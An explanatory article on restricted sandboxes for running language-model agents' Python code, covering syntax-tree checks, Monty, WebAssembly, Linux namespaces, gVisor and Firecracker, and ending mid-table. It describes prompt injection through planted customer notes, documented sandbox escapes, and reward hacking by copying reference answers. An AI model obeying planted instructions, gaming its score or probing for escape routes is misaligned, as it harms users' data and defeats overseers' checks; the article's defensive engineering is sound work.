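# Restricted Python sandboxes for running code written by language models

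## What is a restricted Python sandbox, and what is it for?

A restricted Python sandbox is an environment that runs short Python programs while limiting what they can read, write and call, and what resources they can use. Developers build these sandboxes mainly for language-model agents, systems in which a model like the one behind ChatGPT works through a task over several steps. In many agents, the model acts by writing a short program. The surrounding software runs it immediately and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next step. People rarely read this code before it runs, so the environment has to provide any protection against a bad program.

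Take a shop that gives an agent a table of 1,000 orders and asks for the median delivery delay in each region. Each row holds an order number, a region, a promised date and a delivery date. The model writes five lines:

```python
import pandas as pd
delay = (orders["delivered"] - orders["promised"]).dt.days
table = pd.DataFrame({"region": orders["region"], "delay": delay})
medians = table.groupby("region")["delay"].median()
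print(medians)
```

Pandas is the usual Python library for working with tables. The program subtracts one date from the other, pairs the result with the region, finds the median for each region and prints the list.

### From the prompt to the answer

The host is the process and machine outside the sandbox that start the code and receive its results. It first sends the model a prompt with the question, the column names and a description of what the code may use. The prompt can omit the table's thousand rows because the table is already in the sandbox as a variable called `orders`.

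The five lines reach the host as plain text. Before running any program, Python parses it into a structured form called the syntax tree. In the tree for the last line above, a function-call node contains the name `print` and the argument `medians`. The host can search this tree for anything it does not permit. Here it finds one import, pandas, and checks it against an allowlist, which names what is permitted and excludes everything else. (A denylist does the reverse.) The host also checks the built-ins, the functions that Python makes available without an import. `print` does little harm, but `open` gives access to files and `eval` runs text as code, so a host will often refuse both.

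If the program passes, the host runs it with time and memory limits and sends the printed medians, a few lines of text, back to the model. If the program fails, the host sends back the error message instead, and the model can repair its code. A rollout is one complete run of the agent on one task, from the first prompt to the final answer or score, and may contain one program or dozens.

Now suppose that forty of the orders have a postcode but no region. The sandbox has no internet connection, so the code cannot look up the postcodes. The host can provide a host function, say `region_of(postcode)`. The program calls it like any other Python function, but the host checks the request, does the lookup, and passes only the answer into the sandbox.

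### Why agents write code

The common alternative is to have the model call one tool at a time. It writes the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a structured text format, and the host runs the tool and returns the result to the model before the next step. If the shop's only tool fetched a single order, the agent would need a thousand calls, and the model would then have to work out the medians from figures scattered through its prompt. A developer could add a `median_by_region` tool, but the next question might need another tool.

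*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues for Python instead and calls the method CodeAct. Models have seen a lot of code in training, existing packages save developers from writing special tools, and Python's error messages help the model correct itself. The largest advantage is that a program has variables, conditions and loops, so a single action can pass one tool's output to another and repeat the sequence for every input. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, code gave the best or joint best success rate for 12 of the 17 models tested. The strongest model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and it needed about two fewer turns when using code. Weak models gained little, since no open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

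In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 items from BFCL v4, a standard test of function calling. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, though most of the individual differences lie within the margin of error. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with code than with JSON because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. Patel and colleagues interpret the result as a divide between model generations, but that doesn't quite fit, because one of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, came out seven months after GPT-5, which didn't have this problem.

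Code also saves tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models on 119 tasks in a mock company with 42 tools. Writing scripts instead of making plain tool calls cut the models' token use by 70 to 90%, because intermediate results no longer passed through the prompt. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 55.5% for another. The third model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The scripts depended on good documentation, however. When Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, the weakest model's success rate with code fell to 16%, far below its rate with plain tool calls.

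A later form of the idea puts the prompt in the sandbox. If the shop handed over ten years of customer letters, no model could take them in at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store such a text as a variable in a Python session that persists between steps. The model first receives only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search and cut up the variable, and that code can call another model on any piece, in a loop if needed. The main model receives only a short extract of what the code prints. The process ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`, and the host returns its contents as the answer.

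With GPT-5, this design answered 91.3% of questions over collections of 1,000 documents, while a CodeAct agent with a search tool answered 51.0%. An ordinary coding agent given the documents in a file did about as well, at 94.0%, so on that test most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text out of the prompt. The calls to a second model helped more on a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset, where the score was 58.0 out of 100 with them and 43.9 without. The calls can also get expensive, because one line of Python can start a thousand of them. Zhang and colleagues list "exploding sub-call costs" among the side effects they leave to future work.

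The freedom behind all these results also makes a sandbox necessary. A JSON call can only name a tool that a developer has listed, but an unrestricted Python program can do whatever Python can do on the host machine. The host can, however, inspect the whole program before any of it runs, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts among the main reasons for using code in agents.

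### What a sandbox limits, and why

The shop's program has to read one table and doesn't need to write anything. A longer job might want a scratch directory, the one place where sandboxed code may write files, which the host usually deletes after the rollout. The program calls pandas, `print` and perhaps `region_of`, and uses a fraction of a second and a few megabytes. A restricted sandbox limits what code can read, write, call and consume, setting each limit somewhat above what the task requires and far below what the machine could provide.

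Most of what goes wrong is probably unintentional. The model might overwrite the promised date with the delay, so that the next program in the same session uses the wrong data and prints plausible but incorrect results. It might also write a loop that never ends. *Secure code execution*, Hugging Face's guide to smolagents, a library for agents that write Python, lists plain model error first among the risks. The guide rates this risk as low but reports cases in which a model attempted to run potentially dangerous code while trying to be helpful. Simple measures, such as read-only data and a time limit, deal with many of these accidents.

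Instructions planted in the data are a worse threat. Suppose the order table has a column for delivery notes, which customers fill in themselves. When the model prints a few rows to see what the column contains, the customers' notes enter its prompt alongside the shop's instructions. If a note contains instructions to collect addresses and send them somewhere, the model may write code that does so. This is called prompt injection, and it affects real sandboxes. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an escape from the local smolagents sandbox that required a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Hugging Face's guide also mentions compromised models and members of the public who misuse an agent that is open to them.

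Code can produce a worthless result even in a sandbox that keeps the machine safe. Developers often score a rollout against a reference answer (the correct solution, label or hidden test), and in training they adjust the model towards rollouts that score well. If the code can read the file with the correct medians, copying that file gets the maximum score, and training will reinforce the copying. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Preventing it here depends mostly on what the code can read and who computes the score.

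Code that depends on the current date can also give results that nobody can reproduce. Some of the 1,000 orders have not arrived yet, and a model may reasonably count their delay up to today. With that small change, the same five lines give one median on Monday and another on Thursday. That may be fine for the shop, but a developer comparing two hundred rollouts of the same task cannot tell whether the agent improved or the date changed. Such developers prefer deterministic utilities, which are functions that always return the same output for the same input. `region_of` is deterministic as long as the host looks up postcodes in a fixed list.

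### Cooperative and adversarial code

How secure a sandbox must be depends on the threat model, a statement of who or what might misuse the sandbox and by what means. Under a cooperative threat model, developers assume that the code may contain mistakes but is not designed to escape. Under an adversarial threat model, they assume that the code may be designed to escape, either because of the language model itself or because of text planted in its input. A gap that non-malicious code would hit once in a million runs is tolerable in the cooperative case but not in the adversarial one, because an attacker needs to find it only once.

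Developers use the word "sandbox" for both, which causes confusion. Rai's sandbox is an ordinary process with resource limits, which the paper describes as "not a container". Hugging Face's guide for version 1.13 of smolagents presented the library's Python interpreter as a first layer of security, though not a completely secure one. But the reference page for version 1.26, *Python code executors*, states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and tells anyone with untrusted code to run it on a remote machine.

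The threat model can also change when the code doesn't. The cooperative assumption is reasonable as long as the order table holds only dates and regions from the shop's own database. It stops being reasonable once the table includes customer notes, because a note could contain instructions that the model follows. A model whose training has rewarded shortcuts falls between the cooperative and hostile cases. Its goal isn't to harm the host, but it may exploit any gap in the sandbox that raises its score.

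### SPEAR, a sandbox for a trusted agent

In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a LinkedIn agent of the same name that improves prompts. It is a fairly pure example of the cooperative design. LinkedIn uses language models as judges, for instance to check whether its recruiting assistant has extracted a job's location correctly. SPEAR rewrites a judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts agree better with those of human annotators. The agent chooses the order in which it uses its four tools. `evaluate` runs the current prompt over a set of examples, `python` analyses the results, `set_prompt` installs a new version and `finish` stops the run.

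One judge had to sort another agent's use of its tools into five classes. With the original prompt, its agreement with the human labels was 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. SPEAR's first program was similar to the shop's five lines: it grouped a table and counted how often the judge had mistaken each class for each other one. The judge was mistaking rare classes for the most common one. SPEAR rewrote the definitions of the two classes it confused most often, evaluated the new prompt, and counted again. Agreement reached 0.98 after 28 steps in the best of five runs and 0.86 in the worst. Almost all of this gain depended on the Python tool.

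The tool's restrictions fit in a small table.

| What the sandbox limits | SPEAR's rule |
|---|---|
| Reading | A read-only view of the evaluation table, and the current prompt as read-only text |
| Writing | One scratch directory for each run |
| Calling | Eight modules (pandas, numpy, json, re, collections, itertools, math, statistics); no network, no shell, no `eval` or `exec` |
| Consuming | 60 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each program |

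The host allows exceptions to two of these rules. The agent can change the prompt by calling `set_prompt`, although its code cannot. The code cannot open a network connection, but it can call `llm()`, a host function that sends text to another model and returns the reply, which the agent uses to draft new prompts. The host also trims the conversation as it grows, so the agent saves its findings in files in the scratch directory and rereads them before each rewrite.

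Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent shortcuts. The agent may evaluate a prompt on a few rows to save time, but a partial score never counts as its best result, so it cannot raise its record by choosing easy rows. The sandbox also hides the content of the validation rows, which SPEAR uses to select its best prompt. The Python restrictions could not make the scores reproducible, because GPT-4o, the model that acts as judge, gave varying answers to borderline rows even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice from its output. Across repeated runs of the same prompt, kappa had a standard deviation of up to 0.28.

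Lu and colleagues say that none of this is meant to stop an attacker. They assume a trusted model and internal data, and they list process isolation as "advisory". They describe the syntax-tree check, which decides which modules a program may import, as "known-leaky". If the data are sensitive, they advise running the tool on a machine without network access. They saw no attempt to escape in more than 200 logged runs, but call this "operational experience, not a security evaluation". That seems right, since the agent had little reason to try in those runs. For tables with user-supplied content, they would want stronger isolation, using either a container, which the operating system separates from the rest of the machine, or WebAssembly, an instruction format that runs inside its own confined runtime.

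## Can the Python language be cut down until it is safe?

SPEAR's leaky import check uses the oldest way to restrict Python, which is to keep the ordinary interpreter and remove the dangerous parts. What remains is real Python, so pandas works as usual, and the checking code can be short.

### How the host takes things away

The host parses the program with `ast`, a module in Python's standard library, without running any of it. In the resulting tree, the line that computes the delay in the order program is an assignment that subtracts one column of the table from another.

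Besides checking imports and looking for names like `open`, the host can reject whole constructs, such as `while` loops or class definitions. It can also reject attributes that begin with a double underscore, which Python uses for its own internals. The order program contains none of these, so it passes if pandas is on the allowlist.

The host then compiles the program into instructions for the interpreter. Python's `compile` function accepts either text or a tree, and a careful host gives it the tree that was checked. If the host gave it the original text instead, Python would parse that text again, and any difference between the two parses could let unchecked code through.

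When the program runs, Python looks for `print` among the program's own variables and then among the built-ins, of which there are normally about 150. The host can replace the dictionary of built-ins with a much shorter one, and the order program needs only `print` from it. The same dictionary controls imports, because Python carries out every `import` statement by calling a built-in named `__import__`. The host puts its own version there, which checks the allowlist again.

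Now suppose the model wants older orders for comparison and adds this line:

```python
old = open("orders_2019.csv").read()
```

Its tree looks roughly like this:

```text
assignment to "old"
  call of attribute "read", on the result of:
    call of name "open"
      argument: "orders_2019.csv"
```

The host finds the name `open` and rejects the program before any of it runs. If a bug in the checker let the line through, Python would look for `open` in the short dictionary, find nothing and stop with an error.

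The model could also write `pd.read_csv("orders_2019.csv")`, the usual way to load such a file. This line contains no forbidden name. The short dictionary doesn't stop it either, because a Python function uses the built-ins of the module that defines it, and pandas loaded with the full set, so the file opens. To prevent this, the host needs a separate rule for `read_csv` and for every other pandas function that reads or writes files.

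### Three rule sets from 2026

The rule sets used in practice differ a good deal in which parts of Python they remove. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs, each of which queries one database. In *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a model writes small functions that compute a property of a DNA or RNA sequence. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), models write programs that play unfamiliar games or construct a neural network to play them.

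| | DrugClaw | SeqMaestro | Lehmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted imports | `json`, `math`, `re`, `statistics` | A short list | 24 modules, including `numpy`, `random` and `time` |
| Forbidden syntax | `while`, `with`, `class`, `lambda`, `global`, `nonlocal`, asynchronous code | Anything outside a function except imports | None, but the host records `while` loops |
| Names | 24 built-ins permitted, 11 explicitly blocked | No `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr` | 20 forbidden names, plus NumPy's file functions |
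| Double-underscore attributes | Blocked on the database object | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere |
| Separate process | None described | No | Yes, with an empty working directory |

None of the three would accept the shop's five lines. The DrugClaw and Lehmann lists leave out pandas, and SeqMaestro allows no assignments outside a function.

DrugClaw bans `while` to prevent endless loops, but a `for` loop over a trillion numbers would pass the check, and only the timer would stop it. When a program fails a check or runs out of time, the host runs the database's standard query instead and logs the failure without telling the user.

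SeqMaestro and Lehmann both forbid `getattr`, which could otherwise bypass any check of names. The function takes an attribute's name as a string, which a program can build while it runs, so the name may never appear in the syntax tree. SeqMaestro also compiles the tree it inspected, for the reason given above, and counts the functions it discards. The researchers can therefore see the number of candidates shrink if a prompt starts to produce unusable code.

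Lehmann's rules are meant to prevent cheating as much as to provide safety. The experiment tests whether a model can write a network's weights by design, so a program that trained the network or contained a long table of answers would invalidate the test. Some signs of cheating are ambiguous, and the host records these without rejecting the program. It flagged 210 of 3,719 networks, 193 of them for a `while` loop. Excluding the flagged networks changed no reported success rate by more than 0.023.

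The threat models differ too. Lehmann assumes a "non-adversarial writer" that might accidentally read data or fit parameters. Saveliev and colleagues worry that a malicious file could steer the model into writing harmful code, because the prompts contain rows of the user's data. They claim only that their checks make "accidental or casual misuse difficult", and they say that stopping a patient attacker would require isolating the process, which they have not attempted. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to get from the database object into the host process, and they put a proxy around that object to block the attempt. The other two rule sets are broader, because they block the same attributes on every object in the program.

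SeqMaestro's strict checks also cover only the short functions that one model proposes. A separate agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol with a shell and file access, carried out the published analyses. It wrote code that the checks did not cover, often to make sense of unfamiliar data files, which could contain planted instructions.

### Why subtraction leaks

Removing a name from Python doesn't remove the object it refers to. Every value refers to its class, every class refers to its parent and its descendants, and functions refer to the global variables of the module that defines them. Python needs these links, and ordinary libraries use them constantly. A program that follows enough of them can reach a function that the host tried to remove. All three rule sets therefore cover double-underscore attributes, which contain many of the links.

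When one module imports another, the imported module normally becomes an attribute of the first. Code may therefore be able to reach a dangerous module through a harmless one on the allowlist, without an import statement for the host to check. To rule this out, the host's developers would have to review everything that each permitted module exposes, and repeat the review after every update. Lehmann's ban on NumPy's file functions is a small part of that work.

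Python's developers tried this approach in the 1990s. They shipped a module called `rexec`, which ran code with fewer built-ins and imports, and another called `Bastion`, which wrapped an object so that code could call only selected methods, much as DrugClaw's proxy does. A redesign of Python's classes then gave code new ways to escape these restrictions, and nobody took on the work of blocking them. The developers disabled both in Python 2.3, in 2003, and removed them in Python 3.

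Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, made another attempt with pysandbox. He abandoned it in 2013 after other programmers repeatedly escaped from it. He concluded that the design was broken and advised people to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

RestrictedPython, which comes from the Zope web framework, is still maintained. It rewrites a program's syntax tree so that operations such as reading an attribute go through guard functions, which the application supplies. Its maintainers state in the documentation that it is not a sandbox, and they still have to update it as Python changes. In 2025 they dropped support for the `except*` clause, introduced in Python 3.11, because a bug in the interpreter let code use it to bypass the guards.

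### smolagents and its two escapes

The local interpreter in smolagents doesn't use Python's compiler for the agent's code at all. Hugging Face wrote an evaluator, `LocalPythonExecutor`, that goes through the syntax tree and carries out each node itself. For the subtraction in the order program, it works out the left side, then the right side, and then subtracts the right from the left. A construct fails if the evaluator has no routine for it, so the supported syntax forms an allowlist. The evaluator can also inspect values while the program runs, which a check before the run cannot do. By default, each program is limited to 30 seconds and 50,000 characters of printed output.

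The values that the evaluator handles are still ordinary Python objects. When it reaches `groupby`, it calls the real pandas, and it can't control what happens inside pandas.

This weakness led to a serious vulnerability in smolagents 1.14.0. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host, despite the checks before and during execution. Hugging Face fixed the problem in version 1.17.0. NVD gives no severity score of its own, but running arbitrary code on the host is the worst possible failure for a sandbox of this kind. The other escape that year, the prompt-injection case CVE-2025-9959, came through the internal links, because the evaluator's checks on double-underscore attributes were incomplete.

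Hugging Face has steadily lowered its claims about the interpreter's security. An early version of the guide said that the company had rebuilt the interpreter "from the ground up" for security and had never seen it damage anything. Hugging Face admitted that it was "not watertight", but gave the mild example of a model with access to an image package filling the hard disk with thousands of pictures. The current documentation says that the interpreter is not a security sandbox and tells users to run untrusted code in Docker or on one of three hosted services.

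### Monty starts with no access

Pydantic, the company behind a popular Python library for validating data, took the opposite approach and wrote a new interpreter, Monty, for a subset of Python. Monty is written in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. It contains no code for reading a file on the host, opening a network connection or starting a process. Pydantic's *Security Model* states that, for a program with no mounts and no host functions, "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM", the part of Monty that executes instructions.

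When the program calls `open` on the old order file, Monty suspends it and passes the host a description of the operation. If the developer has mounted a directory containing the file, a component on the host reads it and the program continues. Otherwise the program gets an error. A call to `region_of` suspends the program in the same way. By default a program also gets the time and a random seed, but the developer can fix both.

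Monty's list of functions shows how different this is from removing parts of Python. Pydantic's *Built-in functions* includes `open`, `eval`, `exec` and `getattr`, which SeqMaestro and Lehmann both forbid. They're much less dangerous in Monty, because its objects are its own data structures. A program that follows every link from value to class reaches only more of these structures, because the standard interpreter, CPython, isn't present.

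Monty deliberately implements only part of Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* describes a subset of Python 3.14 that should behave exactly like CPython except where the documentation lists a difference. Pydantic's *The Python Subset* lists nested functions, `lambda`, simple classes and dataclasses (a short form of class for storing data) as supported. Pydantic says Monty rejects other constructs, including generator functions, `del` and `async with`. Coverage has grown quickly, since Monty had no classes when the developer Simon Willison tried it in February 2026. He had a coding agent examine it again in May, and his *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that unsupported features generally produce clean errors instead of reaching the host.

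For the order program, the lack of pandas is the bigger problem. Pandas depends on compiled C code, which code inside Monty cannot call. The model would have to group and sort the delays with plain loops, or the developer would have to provide the calculation as a host function. But host functions run with all the permissions of the host process, so each one needs its own checks.

Monty's memory limit is part of the interpreter too. A program that tries to build a string of a trillion characters gets an error before Monty requests the memory. But Pydantic guarantees nothing about the state of a session after it hits a memory or time limit, and tells developers to discard the session. Monty doesn't discard it automatically, so a later program in the same session might run on corrupted data and appear to succeed.

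### What the bounties found

Pydantic called Monty experimental from the start, and in 2026 began offering rewards for breaking it. In the first round, Pydantic put a secret on a public server and promised $5,000 to whoever could read it. The round drew almost 1.5 million requests. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that a researcher obtained the secret in less than 48 hours.

Two bugs combined to make this possible. Monty's garbage collector, which frees objects that a program can no longer reach, sometimes freed one that was still in use. That alone would probably have caused only a crash. But a small section of Monty's code switched off some of Rust's protections and was safe only if objects in use were never freed. An attacker could put their own data where the object had been and then run code on the server. Pydantic fixed the collector in version 0.0.16. It also strengthened the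 handling of files after another researcher found a weakness there, which did not expose the secret.

Hewitt credits Monty's design for the fact that over a million attacks produced only one vulnerability. That figure counts requests to the server, and one person probing a sandbox may send thousands, so the time to the first escape, under two days, is probably a better measure. Hewitt also concedes that the collector's design still allows the same kind of mistake, although a new audit of the unprotected sections made him confident that no memory errors remained.

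The next round supports him so far. It began at the end of May with a $10,000 bounty, and Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports crashes and problems with resource limits, but no escape. Pydantic then raised the bounty to $20,000 for a last round in August, after which it planned to release version 1 and remove the warnings that it was too early to use Monty. Pydantic has since said that the round ran through August but did not give a result. Some companies were using Monty in production before that.

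Between the first and third rounds, Pydantic also moved Monty out of the host's process. Each session now runs in a separate worker process, so a crash kills the worker but leaves the agent running, and the host can stop a program that Monty's own time limit fails to stop. Workers start without the host's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. But by default, one worker serves up to 1,000 sessions in turn, so an attacker who took it over could see the sessions that followed. Pydantic advises using a new worker for every session when users don't trust each other.

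### Standard Python inside WebAssembly

A developer can also keep CPython but start with no outside access, by compiling the whole interpreter to WebAssembly. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that its runtime provides. Python code can follow every internal link in the interpreter and still be inside that block.

One version uses WASI, a standard set of system functions for WebAssembly programs outside the browser, and leaves out much of what an attacker would want. PyMode runs CPython 3.13 this way on Cloudflare's servers, and its *Limitations* states that programs cannot open ordinary network sockets, use threads or start another process. Pyodide, the other common version, runs in browsers and other JavaScript environments. It includes compiled versions of many scientific packages, including pandas, so the order program could run unchanged.

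Pyodide also lets Python code call JavaScript, which is useful on a web page but dangerous on a server. *mcp-run-python*, an earlier tool from Pydantic, ran agents' programs in Pyodide without restricting those calls. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), a critical advisory, warns that any such program could change the JavaScript environment around it and take over the server, without needing to break WebAssembly.

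A developer can combine the two designs. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty in WebAssembly and called the result a "sandbox-in-a-sandbox". An attacker would have to break Monty first and then the WebAssembly runtime.

### How fast the sandboxes start

Speed is Monty's main selling point. Pydantic, the vendor, measured the times below, in milliseconds, and reports them in *Monty*. The middle column is the time to get a new sandbox and compute 1 + 1 in it. The last column also includes the time for ten more commands, sent as a simple agent might send them.

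| Sandbox | New sandbox | New sandbox plus ten commands |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monty, local | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| CPython on WASI | 16 | 200 |
| Docker, local | 195 | 900 |
| Hosted sandbox service | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Pyodide in Deno, a JavaScript runtime | 2,700 | 2,700 |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Its time measures how long it takes to get a worker from a pool the application has already created, whereas the others have no pool. Monty also keeps its state between commands, while the other set-ups in this test rerun all the previous commands each time, making 55 executions instead of ten. A developer could avoid some of this repetition by keeping a Python session open inside the container. However, Pydantic describes the Docker row as a command sent to a container that was already running, so a new container would presumably take longer.

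Monty has also become slower to start. In February, when Monty still ran inside the application, Willison quoted Pydantic's claim that it started in "single digit microseconds". It now takes 0.80 milliseconds, at least eighty times as long. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the move to separate processes probably explains much of the difference. The slower start seems reasonable, since the application can now survive a crash in Monty.

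The shop would hardly notice even the 0.9 seconds Docker takes to start a new sandbox and run ten commands, because a model may take several seconds to write each program. In training, however, the same delay over hundreds of thousands of rollouts adds up to days of machine time.

### Do most agents need a full sandbox?

Pydantic announced Monty under the title "you probably don't need a full sandbox", according to Plushcap's *Pydantic Monty*, a summary of the post. The reasoning is that an agent's program mostly needs loops, conditions and a few functions from the host, which a small interpreter can provide with less overhead than a container. Talk Python's *Monty* (2026), a podcast interview with Pydantic's founder Samuel Colvin, reports that a container adds "a full second of cold start overhead" and the complexity of another service.

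That is convincing for agents that mainly call tools and combine the results, but much less so for agents that analyse data. SPEAR's list of permitted modules begins with pandas and numpy, and Monty can run neither. For data analysis, the realistic choice is therefore some form of CPython with a protective layer around it.

Security is the other difficulty. Prefect, whose FastMCP software runs agents' code on Monty by default, helped pay for the second bounty because, as it explained in Pydantic's announcement of that round, "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" when the interpreter runs embedded in the application. Monty therefore has to be a security boundary when it is only a few months old, a role for which CPython's developers still don't offer their interpreter after decades of finding its memory errors. Pydantic itself sells a version isolated by the operating system for customers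 who want stronger protection.

Under a cooperative threat model, Monty is probably more than the shop needs, and a better choice than a syntax-tree check if the job can do without pandas, because a feature Monty's developers forget causes an error, while one missing from a denylist may give the program access to a file. Once the order table includes customer notes, though, the evidence for relying on the interpreter alone is thin. One bounty round produced no escape, but an earlier one lasted less than two days.

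For this case, the *Threat Model* of *Hermetic*, a tool that blocks unwanted side effects from inside Python, recommends an operating-system sandbox as "the actual security boundary", with Hermetic's guard inside it to give quick, readable errors. The guard alone is enough if the only concern is accidents. The same arrangement suits Monty, whose worker process has no such boundary by default. An ordinary process keeps the file permissions of the user who started it, so an attacker who broke the interpreter could read every file that user can.

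## How do the operating system and virtual machines confine the code?

A Python program can do calculations in its own memory, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another process, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lines `open("orders_2019.csv")` and `pd.read_csv("orders_2019.csv")` look different in a syntax tree, but both lead to the same system call. If the kernel blocks that call, the program cannot open the file, regardless of which pandas function, internal link or interpreter bug it used to make the call.

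A developer who sets limits at this level therefore doesn't need to know every way Python code can reach a file. But the limits apply to a whole process, so they can't let pandas read a file while forbidding the model's own code to read it. The kernel also has bugs, and sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code can still reach.

### A separate process

The simplest measure is to run the code in its own process, as Monty now does with each session. The host can start the process without passing on its environment variables and set time and memory limits that the kernel enforces. These measures add almost no overhead beyond the time Python takes to load.

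As with Monty's workers, though, the program can still read whatever the user who started it can read. It also keeps that user's network connection.

### Namespaces and an empty filesystem

Linux namespaces change what a process can see. A program in its own process namespace sees only itself and the processes it starts. A mount namespace gives it a separate arrangement of files, and a new network namespace has no connection to the outside. Other namespaces separate user accounts, host names and the channels processes use to exchange data.

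Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, sets up these namespaces for a single command. It starts with an empty filesystem and adds only the directories on the developer's allowlist, each either read-only or writable. Files outside those directories, such as `orders_2019.csv`, don't exist inside the sandbox, so the developer doesn't need rules to block them.

Docker containers combine the same namespaces with a packaged filesystem, a standard filter for system calls, and control groups (cgroups), which limit the total resources of a group of processes. They need little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 running at once took up 5% of the memory of a 2-terabyte machine. The programs inside presumably use most of that memory, since a container has no kernel of its own.

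The shared kernel is the main weakness of both tools. Code in a namespace makes system calls to the host's kernel, and a bug in how the kernel handles one of those calls may let the code escape.

### Seccomp and Landlock

Seccomp, a filter built into Linux, lets a process permanently give up system calls it doesn't need, such as those for inspecting other processes. The filter can check the type of call and its simple arguments. It can't reliably check a file name, because the call contains only the name's memory address, and another thread could change the text there after the check.

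Landlock, a newer part of Linux, restricts a process's access to files. The process lists the directories it will use and its rights in each, and the kernel then blocks all other file access. Neither tool requires administrator rights.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which trains agents to work on the command line, defines a sandbox of this kind in four conditions. In slightly simplified notation:

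```text
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
net(P)    = ∅
wall(P)   ≤ T
```

Here P is the program together with every process it starts, W is the writable workspace, R is the set of read-only paths and T is the time allowed. For the shop, W would be the scratch directory, and R would contain the order table and Python's libraries. Landlock enforces the read and write conditions, and a network namespace removes network access. A watchdog process outside the sandbox kills the whole session, including any background jobs, when the time limit expires.

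Filtering system calls trades compatibility for security. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, whereas a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A filter that lets any data-analysis program run therefore leaves much of the kernel exposed, because hiding most of the kernel would break ordinary software.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines seccomp and Landlock in one tool. A supervisor outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to reach. Sandlock will not start on Linux versions before 6.12 because Landlock in those versions lacks some of the rules it needs. All ten published checks gave the right result, but they test ordinary cases, such as reading a forbidden file, not attempts to break out of the sandbox.

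### gVisor

Code sandboxed with kernel tools alone is "only one system call away from host compromise", according to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google. gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program on the host, intercepts each system call from the sandboxed code, and handles the call itself.

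When the program requests its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own process table and returns it without involving the host. When a request requires the host, the Sentry makes its own calls from a small permitted set and never passes on the program's call. To escape, an attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

The second kernel makes every intercepted system call slower, and programs can't use Linux features that the Sentry lacks. The order program would slow down mostly while loading pandas, which opens many files. Subtracting the dates needs almost no system calls, so it should run at close to normal speed.

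gVisor doesn't stop attacks that infer data from the timing of a shared processor, or code that misuses access the developer has granted. Shemyakov, in *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents*, runs agents' code in a gVisor container with a 500 MB memory limit, and lists filtering of network traffic among the things to add before real use. Without it, a planted customer note could still cause the program to send out addresses, with gVisor working exactly as designed.

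### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware, which the processor keeps separate from the host. An attacker who takes control of that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and still has to get past the virtual machine monitor, the host program that provides the virtual disk and network card.

Agache and colleagues built Firecracker at Amazon because existing virtual machine monitors were too large and slow for short jobs. QEMU, the usual choice, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker has about 50,000. It leaves out USB, graphics and Windows support, among other things. Its microVMs boot in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 per second. Each adds less than 5 MB of memory on top of what is used inside the microVM. A blog summary of the paper, also called *Firecracker* (2020), gives the measured overhead as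 about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU.

The boot time doesn't include loading the Python interpreter and pandas, because it is measured only until the first program inside the machine starts, according to the specification quoted in the blog post *Firecracker* (2021).

Amazon runs its customers' short programs in Firecracker. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two hosted services for agents' code, also use Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes another agent sandbox, chose Firecracker as the most strongly isolated option that starts fast enough for every job to have its own virtual machine. A microVM shares the processor with other workloads on the host and relies on the host kernel's support for virtualization. It also needs hardware virtualization, which not every rented server offers.

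Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for most of these tools:

| Sandbox | Start-up time | What handles the program's system calls |
|---|---:|---|
| Sandlock (seccomp and Landlock) | 6 ms | The host's kernel |
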